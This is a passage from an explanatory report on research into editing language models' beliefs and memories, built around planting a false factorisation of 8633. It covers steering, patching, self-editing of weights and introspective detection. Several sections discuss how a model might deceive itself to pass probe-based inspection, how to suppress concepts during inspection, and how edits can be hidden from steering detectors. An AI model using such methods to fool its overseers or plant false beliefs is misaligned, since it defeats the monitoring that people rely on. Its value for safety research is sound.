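where h is the stream at one layer and position, v is the direction of the push, and α sets its strength. Researchers often find v by comparing two sets of examples. For a direction that represents truth, Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, used 2,400 quiz questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. At each layer they averaged the activations at the last token of the right answers, did the same for the wrong answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. Differences that have nothing to do with truth, such as the topic of the question, should mostly cancel out.

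Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The difference is v = (4, 0). If the model has just written the false factors of 8633 and its activation is (1, 7), steering with α = 1 gives (5, 7). The first number now matches the average for right answers. The second, which might record which factors the model wrote, stays the same.

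With α = 3, the result would be (13, 7), which may be far outside the range that the later layers can handle. Yang and Jia used strengths between 1.2 and 2.5, depending on the model. When they raised the strength for Olmo 2 7B from 1.5 to 3, the model often added "Nope" or "notwithstanding" right after an answer.

The best layers to edit also vary by model. The researchers steered layers 6 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B but layers 8 to 30 in Olmo. Steering nearly every layer of Llama made it follow each answer with "nor". An edit in the first few layers may come before the model has computed anything relevant, while an edit in the last few has little computation left to influence. Researchers therefore try several settings and keep the gentlest one that works.

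### Copying a state from another run

Patching replaces activations in one run of a model with values recorded from another run. Nikankin and colleagues used it to look for the neurons that do arithmetic. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying one activation from a run of "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run of "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation was enough to cause the shift.

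The numbers 79 and 107, the false factors of 8633, are the true factors of 8453, so an editor could run "The factors of 8453 are" and copy an activation into "The factors of 8633 are". If the model then answered "79 and 107", the edit might have planted a false belief about 8633. But the copied activation might also carry the number 8453, in which case the model would be correctly giving the factors of 8453. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines what a patching experiment tests.

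Good experiments also need controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses two. One is a random change of the same size as the edit, which shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. The other replaces an activation with itself, which should have no effect.

### Making a model take back its answer

Yang and Jia used their truth direction to study when models retract a wrong answer without being asked. In one example, a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although it gives her correct birthplace when asked separately. They collected many such wrong answers, along with correct ones, and let the model continue writing after each. Without steering, three models with 7 or 8 billion weights retracted at most 26 percent of the wrong answers.

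The researchers then steered only at the last token of the answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about people's professions and birthplaces. The last column follows from the precision and recall they report.

| Steering | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% |
| Towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Towards "right" | 0.7% | 0% |

Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract over 70 percent of all their answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions to nearly zero.

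There is evidence that the vector does more than encourage disagreeable wording. After the researchers trained the models to end every answer with either "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", the original vectors still changed which ending the models chose and left the format intact. A direction built from right and wrong answers to the birthplace questions also worked, but it carried over less well to questions about celebrities' children. None of these comparisons used a random vector of the same size, but one would be unlikely to increase retractions when subtracted and almost eliminate them when added.

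A test on school maths problems shows why such a control matters. The researchers took 188 solutions in which Llama had made a mistake, and steered at the first wrong token and the nine before it. In one problem, a download restarts from the beginning after 40 percent, but the model calculated the time for only the remaining 60 percent. When steered towards "wrong", it took into account that the whole file had to download again. Steering towards "wrong" led to the correct final answer in 38 percent of cases, and steering towards "right" did so in 18 percent. All the original solutions were wrong, so nearly half of the improvement might have come from simply disturbing the model rather than from the direction of the steering.

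The experiments are good evidence that an editor can change whether a model treats an answer as true, but the editor doesn't choose the answer. The same vector made Llama reject Hillary Clinton and hundreds of correct names, and any replacement Llama offered came from its own knowledge. If a model were factoring 8633, the vector might make it doubt the correct answer, 89 × 97, or stand by a wrong one, 79 × 107, but the vector contains neither pair of factors.

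### Strengthening one of two answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues came closer to editing a particular belief (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B prompts such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The true answer is Paris. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and both cities could appear in their activations during that reasoning.

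To find out which answer an activation represented, the researchers copied it into a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the x. If the model went on to talk about London, they counted the activation as representing London. They then chose an activation u that represented the answer the model had not picked, and added it at regular intervals while the model reasoned:

h' = (h + αu) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αu‖,

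where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The fraction keeps the edited vector as long as the original, so the edit changes its direction without making it unusually large.

Adding the false answer shifted the final scores towards it in 85.4 percent of cases for Gemma and 75.5 percent for Llama. Adding the true answer shifted them towards it in 66.7 percent of cases for Gemma and 83.3 percent for Llama. Chance would give 50 percent. These figures count any shift in the intended direction, however small. If Paris led London by 5 points before the edit and by 4.9 afterwards, the edit would count as a success, although the model would still most likely answer Paris. The results therefore show that the edits influenced the answer, but not how often they changed it.

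The prompt also contained the false answer, and the model had already represented it. Strengthening an existing candidate is easier than introducing a new one. And an activation that makes the model talk about London doesn't necessarily represent the claim that George Auriol worked there.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that exchanges one concept for another. It uses the Jacobian lens, the tool that translates intermediate activations into words, to find a direction for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, where the directions a and b for two tokens are perpendicular and have length 1, the exchange is

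h' = h + (h · b − h · a)(a − b).

The edit swaps the activation's strength along a with its strength along b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An editor could try swapping 89 with 79 and 97 with 107, since many models have a single token for each of these numbers and the method can't directly handle concepts that take several tokens. But the direction for 89 presumably represents the number itself, whether it is a factor, a price or a page number. To change only the belief about 8633, the editor would have to limit the swap to places where the model is using 89 as a factor of 8633.

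### Writing a number into a calculation

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because we can calculate exactly what a change should produce. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. They had the model compute 347 + 231 (578), but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). When the edit worked, the model answered 573, with only the last digit coming from the second sum.

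These are the percentages of additions in which only the intended digit changed:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

This is the most direct evidence that an editor can write a chosen value into a calculation in progress. The method is coarse, since about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer of the smaller Llama belonged to one of the groups, and it worked about half as often in the larger Llama. Baeumel and colleagues tested it only on addition and subtraction, changing one digit at a time. Turning 8453 into 8633 would require changing the hundreds digit from 4 to 6 and the tens digit from 5 to 3 together.

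The edits also changed a digit of the answer without changing the calculation it belonged to. When the new units digit came from 7 + 5 = 12, the model should have written 2 and carried 1 to the tens, giving 582, but it was more likely to answer 572.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to edit the carry a model computes when adding. In 34 + 27, removing the carry should change the answer from 61 to 51. Dalton used similar but longer sums, in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit. The tests covered two versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. Probes could read the carries from the activations, but steering along the probes' directions didn't control them. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of 64 test cases for the earlier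 version and 12.5 percent for the final one. Ordinary patching, which replaced the activations of eight tokens just before the calculation, never produced the predicted answer.

These failures show that finding a number with a probe isn't enough to replace it. They don't prove that the carries are impossible to edit. The model might spread them over many places or represent them in a way these methods can't isolate, or Dalton might have edited the wrong layer.

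Even a successful patch can be hard to interpret. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that copying activations from "add 10, then double" problems into "add 100, then double" problems made the model more likely to give the first problem's final answer. If the first problem started with 5, the model may have doubled a copied 15 or simply output a copied 30.

Written intermediate results are easier to change, although Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore the changes. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to multiply step by step, then changed numbers in its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was calculating 8493 × 7, it wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

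They also trained a version that stored each intermediate result in a vector instead of in text, and it multiplied almost as accurately. The vector had 20 numbers. A digit x in place k, counting from the right and starting at zero, was stored as a 1 at position 10k + x, and all other positions were 0. An editor could write 79 into this vector by setting positions 9 and 17 to 1 and the rest to 0. Writing a particular number into activations is therefore not inherently hard. In an ordinary model, though, the editor has to discover the format first, and the same number may be stored in several places.

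### How long the edit lasts

An edit to the residual stream can outlast the token at which it happens, because the model computes the cached keys and values from that stream. If W is the matrix that produces the values in a later layer, and we ignore rescaling and the steps in between, steering changes the stored value from Wh to

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

The extra term αWv stays in the cache after the steering stops. A later token that gives this position an attention weight of 0.1 receives a tenth of that term. Steering also changes the keys, which can make later tokens attend more or less to the position.

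Yang and Jia tested this route in Llama. They added the word "is" after each answer so that the model had to continue, then copied only the attention values at the answer's last token from a steered run into an unsteered one. On the birthplace questions, the model then retracted 98 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 57 percent without any edit and 97 percent with full steering. On questions about celebrities' children, it retracted 56 percent, compared with 14 percent without an edit and 82 percent with full steering. Copying the attention weights instead had little effect. Most of the edit's effect therefore came through the values that a cache would store. But retractions come soon after the answer, so this doesn't show that the effect would last for thousands of tokens.

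A model's design also limits how far an edit can reach, as with the 128-token attention limit in half the layers of gpt-oss-120b. In Gemma 4 E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, according to *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. An edit to those 18 layers at one token position therefore affects later tokens only if it changes the text.

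If the software deletes the cache and recomputes it from the text, the edit disappears, but anything the model wrote under the edit's influence remains. So a few seconds of steering could leave a lasting false statement in a notes file.

### Recovering in mid-answer

Models sometimes recover even while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary topics and steered them towards unrelated ones at every token. They found the steering directions with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of features, many of which researchers can interpret. They set the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

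In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while they steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still mentioned Snell's law, which is about light.

With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its answers and improved in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1 percent. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised its improvement rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

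In a separate test of ten steering strengths, the model recovered most often just below the usual setting. Stronger steering made it repeat itself, which left it less able to recover. An editor can therefore prevent recovery by steering more strongly, but the answer will be obviously broken.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because the visible text is enough to prompt a correction. Steering made the correction harder. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. About 95 percent of the restarts without steering succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

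The text doesn't fully explain how the model then stayed on topic. The researchers compared how well the steered model continued from different openings. It scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after its own correction. The wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary passage does, or the model may have some internal means of resisting the push. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not. (Whether a model can also report that someone has steered it is a separate question.)

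A false factorisation would be harder to recover from than a digression about body positions, because the model would have to multiply to find the mistake. Steering towards "right" also makes the model less likely to check. On Yang and Jia's birthplace questions, Llama stopped immediately after 74 percent of its answers without this steering and 99 percent with it. An editor might therefore do best to write the false factors into the text, rather than into the activations, and steer the model to accept them. None of these experiments combined the two edits.

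## Could an AI system make such an edit to itself?

In the experiments so far, researchers edited a model from outside. To change its own belief about 8633, a system would need write access to the process or files that hold its state, and it would need to know which numbers in that state encode the belief. It would also have to keep its later reasoning from restoring the true belief.

### Access, knowledge and keeping the edit in place

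A deployed model usually has no such access, because it only outputs tokens and the developer controls the server it runs on. Even when a model can run code, the code normally runs on a separate machine that holds the user's files, not the model's weights or cache.

In some setups, an AI system could gain access to its own weights. An open-weight model might work as a coding agent on the same computer that stores its weights, with permission to change files. A company might give a model the job of training or serving copies of itself, or an agent might exploit a security flaw. Because the serving software loads the weights when it starts, editing the weights file would normally affect only copies started later. To change its current activations, the system would need access to the serving process itself.

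A system with access to its weights would still need to work out what to change. A model can't perceive its own weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds suggests that asking it wouldn't help much. The system would have to study its weights with the same tools as an outside researcher, or apply a published editing method, which would have the same weaknesses as when anyone else uses it.

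Keeping the edit in place may be the hardest part for a fact like this one, because the system could discover the truth by multiplying 79 by 107. The reasoning that led to the edit also contains the true factors, so the system would have to remove that too. An instruction never to multiply 79 by 107 might prevent the check, but a capable model would wonder why it was there. The system has to know the truth when it makes the edit but not afterwards, which is easiest if it edits its weights and then starts a new conversation.

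### Models that have edited their own weights

No published work appears to show a model editing its own weights or activations to change a belief. In the closest experiments, from November 2026, several groups gave models access to their own weights and asked them to get better at maths. These experiments built on work by Takehi and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

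In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a 27-billion-weight model inspect its weights and test changes to them. Ling, Zhong and colleagues had the 0.8-billion-weight model edit itself in *Self-WSP* (2026). In Zhang and Li's *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a 27-billion-weight model wrote programs that changed its weights over five rounds. No one trained the models during these experiments.

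| Study | Best result on maths problems not used to make the edits | Which model proposes the next edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | From 57.2% to 63.8% | The original |
| Ling and colleagues | From 11.8% to 62.2% | The edited one |
| Zhang and Li | From 76.3% to 77.75% | The edited one |

One kind of edit that Fan and colleagues' model used was

W ← W − αuuᵀW,

where W is a matrix through which a layer writes to the residual stream, u is a direction of length 1, and α is the fraction of that direction to remove. If a layer was going to write (3, 4), and u is (1, 0) with α = 0.05, it now writes (2.85, 4).

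To choose u, the model compared its activations on answers it finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. Its first edits, in late layers, made it worse. It then averaged over 20 answers of each kind at layer 8 and removed 5 percent of the difference, which raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. The best edit came from another session and was even simpler, adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Both edits helped the model stop repeating itself and finish its answers, but neither gave it a new fact.

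The same model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise and told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in a layer 30 matrix and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy rose from 0 to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the layer 30 matrix would have raised it to 55 percent. A false factorisation would be much harder to find than such a large weight.

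The outcome depended heavily on model size. Under the same rules, a model with 2 billion weights made no edit, one with 4 billion broke its copy and withdrew the changes, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

Ling and colleagues' results show that a successful self-edit needn't involve much understanding. Their small model made 11,580 proposals, 69 percent of them invalid, and an outer program tested each one and kept those that seemed to help. When the list of weights was in layer order, 62 percent of the model's valid edits were to the first layer, compared with 2.9 percent when the list was shuffled. For its most successful edit from the original weights, the model's stated reason was to undo an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by about that number again. Its whole explanation for another edit was "The cost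 of one chair is $11." With the shuffled list, random edits did about as well as the model's own on one of the two maths tests but worse on the other.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) argues more generally that a model may find a useful edit by searching, without understanding the weights. A system that wanted to change a belief could try edits on a copy of itself until the copy answered "79 × 107". It would also have to test the copy on related facts and other arithmetic, because the edit might only teach it to say "79 × 107" without changing the belief, or might damage its ability to multiply.

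It is unclear how much the strongest models would improve on this. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 on 42 tasks that involve reading and changing the weights of other networks. The best models could write small game-playing networks from scratch, but when asked to repair a language model, none came close to a repair fitted by ordinary training. The paper also treats adding complex knowledge that a model never had as infeasible with small edits. A single pair of factors isn't complex knowledge, though, and ROME can add a link of that size.

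In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model doing the reasoning kept its original weights, and only the copy changed. If the model had planted a false belief this way, only the copy would have held it, and the model itself would still have had the correct one at the end of the session.

### False notes and self-written training data

A model with a notes file can edit part of its runtime memory. It could write a false note, such as "8633 = 79 × 107, checked", and read it in a new conversation. Sutradhar and Roger's experiments show that training can make a model treat new false facts in its prompt as true, but nobody appears to have tested whether a model would write a false note to mislead itself. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models given false beliefs through prompts dropped them when challenged, so an ordinary model probably wouldn't believe the note for long.

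A note of this kind isn't tampering as defined earlier, because the model writes it through its normal output. Only the model's purpose would distinguish it from an honest mistake, and that purpose may not be recorded anywhere.

A model can influence its own weights by writing training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material and can choose some of the training settings. A separate training step then changes the weights. The system tests the updated model and rewards material that improves the results, so the model learns to write more useful material.

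In one experiment, SEAL had to learn the content of text passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Its accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and the training material it generated worked better than material from GPT-4.1. According to Zhang and Li, SEAL discards the changed weights after each round. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), in principle allows a self-edit to be any program by which a system changes itself, but in practice its model, like SEAL, chooses only the data and settings.

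If SEAL wrote documents about 79 × 107 like those Slocum and colleagues used, nothing in the training step would reject them. The test that follows might reject them, because it rewards correct answers. The false belief would survive only if the test left out 8633 or its answer key had the wrong factors. These experiments therefore show that a model can choose what it will learn within a process that people set up, but they don't show a model choosing to learn something false.

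### Shifting activations on request

A model might also change its activations just by "thinking" differently. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) tested this with neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a signal from their own brain and try to change it. The models saw scores calculated from their activations along a chosen direction. In one task they had to write a sentence that would produce a given score, and in another they had to shift their activations while processing a sentence the researchers supplied. The models could control their activations along some directions but not others.

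A model can write a suitable sentence without access to its own activations. If sentences about spiders have scored highly so far, it can write another one about spiders, and so could anyone else who read the conversation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested four open-weight models with a stricter design meant to address this problem, and found significant control in only some settings. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing the model with an equally competent outside writer. If the model moves its own score further than the outside writer can, it must be using something that the conversation doesn't reveal. The paper found limited control.

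Models seem better at hiding a concept when told to. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told either to think about a concept or to suppress it. When models were told to think about the concept, the Jacobian lens detected it in 76 to 99 percent of trials in nine of the 13 models. When they were told to suppress it, the detection rate was below 10 percent in 11 of the 13. Some models still couldn't suppress the concept as fully as if nobody had mentioned it.

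Suppressing the number 89 doesn't make a model believe that 79 is a factor of 8633. The model may retain the true factors and use them as soon as the instruction ends. These experiments show that a model can influence what is active at the moment, which is much less than replacing a belief.

### Orseau and Ring on altered memories

If an agent changed its own memory, could it later work out what had happened? *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies a closely related problem, in which the agent's surroundings can rewrite its memory. The agent in this model can't write to its memory directly, so it could edit its memory only by acting on its surroundings, which might then change the memory.

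Their idealised agents have unlimited computing power and consider every world that a program could simulate. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and its memory should list every action and observation so far. A true memory has one entry for each step so far, and each new memory extends the previous one without changing it. Any other memory is counterfeit. The agent's policy, π, determines its next action from the memory.

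In this model, an agent that always acts the same way on the same memory can prove that some memories are counterfeit. It runs its policy on the recorded observations and compares the results with the recorded actions:

recorded actions ≠ π(recorded observations) → the memory is counterfeit.

An agent might look for factors of 8633 by trying primes in order. If its memory records that dividing by 79 left a remainder of 22 and that it then announced 79 as a factor, the memory must be false, because the agent would never announce a number that left a remainder. If a forger also changes the remainder to 0, the announcement fits the agent's policy, and this test no longer reveals the forgery. The agent can repeat the division, but it can't repeat most past observations.

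Orseau and Ring then prove that the number of undetected changes can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. Their environment lets the memory grow for, say, 100 steps, cuts off roughly the last half, and changes the last observation that remains. The remaining memory always looks like the start of a normal history. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500 and has no sign that the environment has altered its memory ten times. The environment has also received actions that the agent no longer remembers taking.

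A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, so they next suppose that the agent has one. A forger must now supply a memory of the right length. For this case they offer arguments instead of full proofs, and the result depends on what the agent wants:

- An agent that seeks accurate predictions can be fooled indefinitely, because its behaviour eventually becomes predictable in some worlds. The forger can calculate what it would have done and write that into the memory.
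- An agent that seeks reward has the same weakness if it stops exploring.
- An agent that seeks knowledge can be fooled only a finite number of times, because nobody can consistently predict its actions. Orseau and Ring add that a forger might still get round this by transforming the real memory in some systematic way.

They also considered whether the agent could encrypt its memory, like the notes locked with factors of 8633. This could work only in a world that gives the agent some means of changing its own memory, and not every world does.

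Orseau and Ring fully prove their result about deterministic agents, which always do the same thing when their memory is the same. The environment gives the agent a particular memory and observes its action. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 for any different action. If the agent repeats the old action, it gets no reward and is given the same memory again. A deterministic agent therefore repeats that action forever without reward, whereas an agent that acts at random often picks a different action and is rewarded. Orseau and Ring put the random agent's average reward at 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions. That is right for two actions, but in general it should be 1 − 1/|A|, since only one action fails. The correction strengthens their conclusion, because with ten actions the random agent would average 0.9 rather than 0.1.

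That environment is contrived, but anyone who can restore a saved state has a similar power. They can put the same agent in the same position repeatedly, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, which makes them less predictable. This randomness also weakens the test of comparing recorded actions with the policy, because the policy could have produced more than one action. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent should check its past.

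### What an agent can infer about its past

Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. It doesn't know what it did before, or even how many steps it has taken. All it has is its current memory, m. For an agent that only observes, they propose estimating how likely m is by adding up all the ways it could have arisen:

P(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σ_t γ_t, counting only steps t at which world q produces m.

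Here w_q is the initial weight of world q, which is usually larger for simpler worlds. The weight of step t is γ_t, and Γ is the sum of all the step weights. Earlier steps count for more, because the total would otherwise be infinite.

Suppose two worlds start with equal weight. One always produces the memory m, and the other produces it only at step 10. If the weights of the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first world is 1,024 times as likely as the second. If each step instead has 1 percent less weight than the one before, the first is about 109 times as likely. The agent's conclusion about its past therefore depends heavily on how the steps are weighted, which the agent can't determine from its memory.

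To infer its past, an agent that acts must also work out what it would have done, which depends on what it believed at the time about its past and future. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over every possible sequence of actions, but they suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

They assume that only the memory changes, not the agent's program. Editing a language model's weights also changes its policy, so the edited model would judge its past actions by what it would do now. If the edit makes it announce 79 as a factor, an old record of announcing 89 might look forged.

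### Why would a system deceive itself?

Usually it wouldn't, because an agent needs true beliefs to achieve its goals. Before making an edit, it can compare the best action a, given what it now believes, with the action a′ that it would take afterwards. By its present standards, the cost of the false belief is

L = U(a) − U(a′),

where U is the value it now expects from each action. L can't be negative, because a is the best action available. The edit is worth making only if it brings some separate benefit B that is greater than L. For a system that uses the factors of 8633 to unlock its notes, L may be large. For a system that will never use them again, it may be zero.

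Reward can give a system a reason to make such an edit. Orseau and Ring's reward-seeking agent gets its utility from its latest observation, u = r(o), so it has a reason to make itself observe a high reward if it can, even if nothing else improves. An agent that wants the correct factors to be used has no such reason, because a false memory of success leaves the wrong ones in use. Even if a faulty answer key rewards "79 × 107", a model can give that answer without believing it. Believing it helps only if the grader can detect insincerity or if pretending is harder than believing.

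An agent might also prefer not to know something. Medical researchers often arrange not to know which patients received a drug, so that the knowledge can't bias their judgement. A system that holds the secret factors of an encryption key might want to delete them before an attacker gains access to the system. In both cases, not knowing is enough. A false belief would help only if the system also wanted to mislead the attacker with false factors, and the attacker could check those by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the public key.

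In principle, an inspection gives a model a stronger motive to edit its own beliefs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility. Probes catch the "liar" but miss the "fanatic", which believes its own justifications and so lacks the internal conflict that the probes detect. If inspectors relied on such a probe, a model with something to hide might be more likely to pass if it believed its cover story.

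This would have drawbacks for the model. If it wanted the truth back after the inspection, it would have to store it somewhere, and its later self would need a reason to look there. The inspectors might find it first. If the model gave up the truth for good, it would suffer the loss L for as long as the subject mattered. Suppressing the relevant concept during the inspection would have smaller drawbacks if the model could do it well enough, and it could stop as soon as the inspection ended.

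## Would the model notice that its memory had been changed?

A model could notice a change to its memory in two ways. It could detect the edit from a trace in its own activations, which is a form of introspection. Or it could recheck the edited belief and find it false, without learning where the error came from. Most of the research concerns introspection.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

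The standard experiment, concept injection, steers a model and asks whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) used it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a second prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question to the end of the answer. Control trials used the same prompt without the vector.

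A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The report had to come first because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 control trials, it never reported an injection. It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or write gibberish. When Lindsey injected "ocean" in one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

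The success rate also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. This result is probably a better guide to what would happen in practice, because whoever edited the memory wouldn't announce it.

In another test, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. The model could often name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still repeat the sentence when asked. All the Claude models did this well above chance, so the injection didn't simply make them misread the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies a similar test to models that read images, and checks whether they report an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

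### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence. The model became more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. As a control, Lindsey injected an unrelated word to check that the effect depended on a match with the prefilled word. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer didn't have a similar effect.

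Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether an answer was its own. It could work out again what it would have said, or check its earlier activations for a record of what it had been about to say. The experiment suggests that Opus 4.1 relies at least partly on earlier activations, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two methods, because a model that works out its answer again also starts from the altered activations for the sentence. Either way, the evidence the model uses to recognise its own words is part of its runtime memory, so editing that memory can change the evidence too.

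An editor could try the same method with factoring by writing "79 × 107" into the model's reasoning and injecting matching vectors a few lines earlier. The model might then treat the false factors as its own result. Nobody appears to have tried this with arithmetic.

### How much depends on the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection after it had ended. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it built the key-value cache for a short, fixed exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The words of the exchange were the same with and without the injection, so any evidence of it had to come from the cache.

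With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

The document doesn't help every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. When Qwen was asked a vaguer question, whether any concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text worked best, reaching 84 percent. Falsely telling Qwen that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so its "yes" didn't show which part of its memory had changed.

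Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer directly into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent at around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. So a model's denial doesn't prove that its activations contain no trace of the edit.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests how Gemma 3 27B could notice an injection. Some features in later layers make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects one. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to unusual changes in many directions and suppress those later features. The researchers suspected that training models to deny having thoughts made them less willing to report an injection. When they removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms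 rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, with no false alarms. It named the right concept in 71.2 percent of trials.

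They had expected training to work because, under simple assumptions, the best possible detector depends on

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where v is the injected vector, α is its strength, and Σ records how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose one number in an activation usually varies by about 2 and another by about 0.5. Adding 1 to the first gives a score of 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, while adding 1 to the second gives a score of 2. An editor who wants to hide a change should therefore push in directions that vary a lot anyway.

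The trained models also generalized less than the formula would allow. Gemma 2 9B detected at least about two thirds of the vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those from its training. It detected at most 9 percent of the vectors for the same concepts that were built by other methods and pointed in quite different directions. An attacker could look for a direction that the training had missed.

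Being able to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards particular wrong answers to 150 trivia questions. Detection training raised the rate of these answers from 21.2 to 34.8 percent in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 14.1 to 39.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also seriously damaged Gemma, whose score on school maths problems fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, so it would be worse at finding the error in 79 × 107.

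### Why so many models say "apple"

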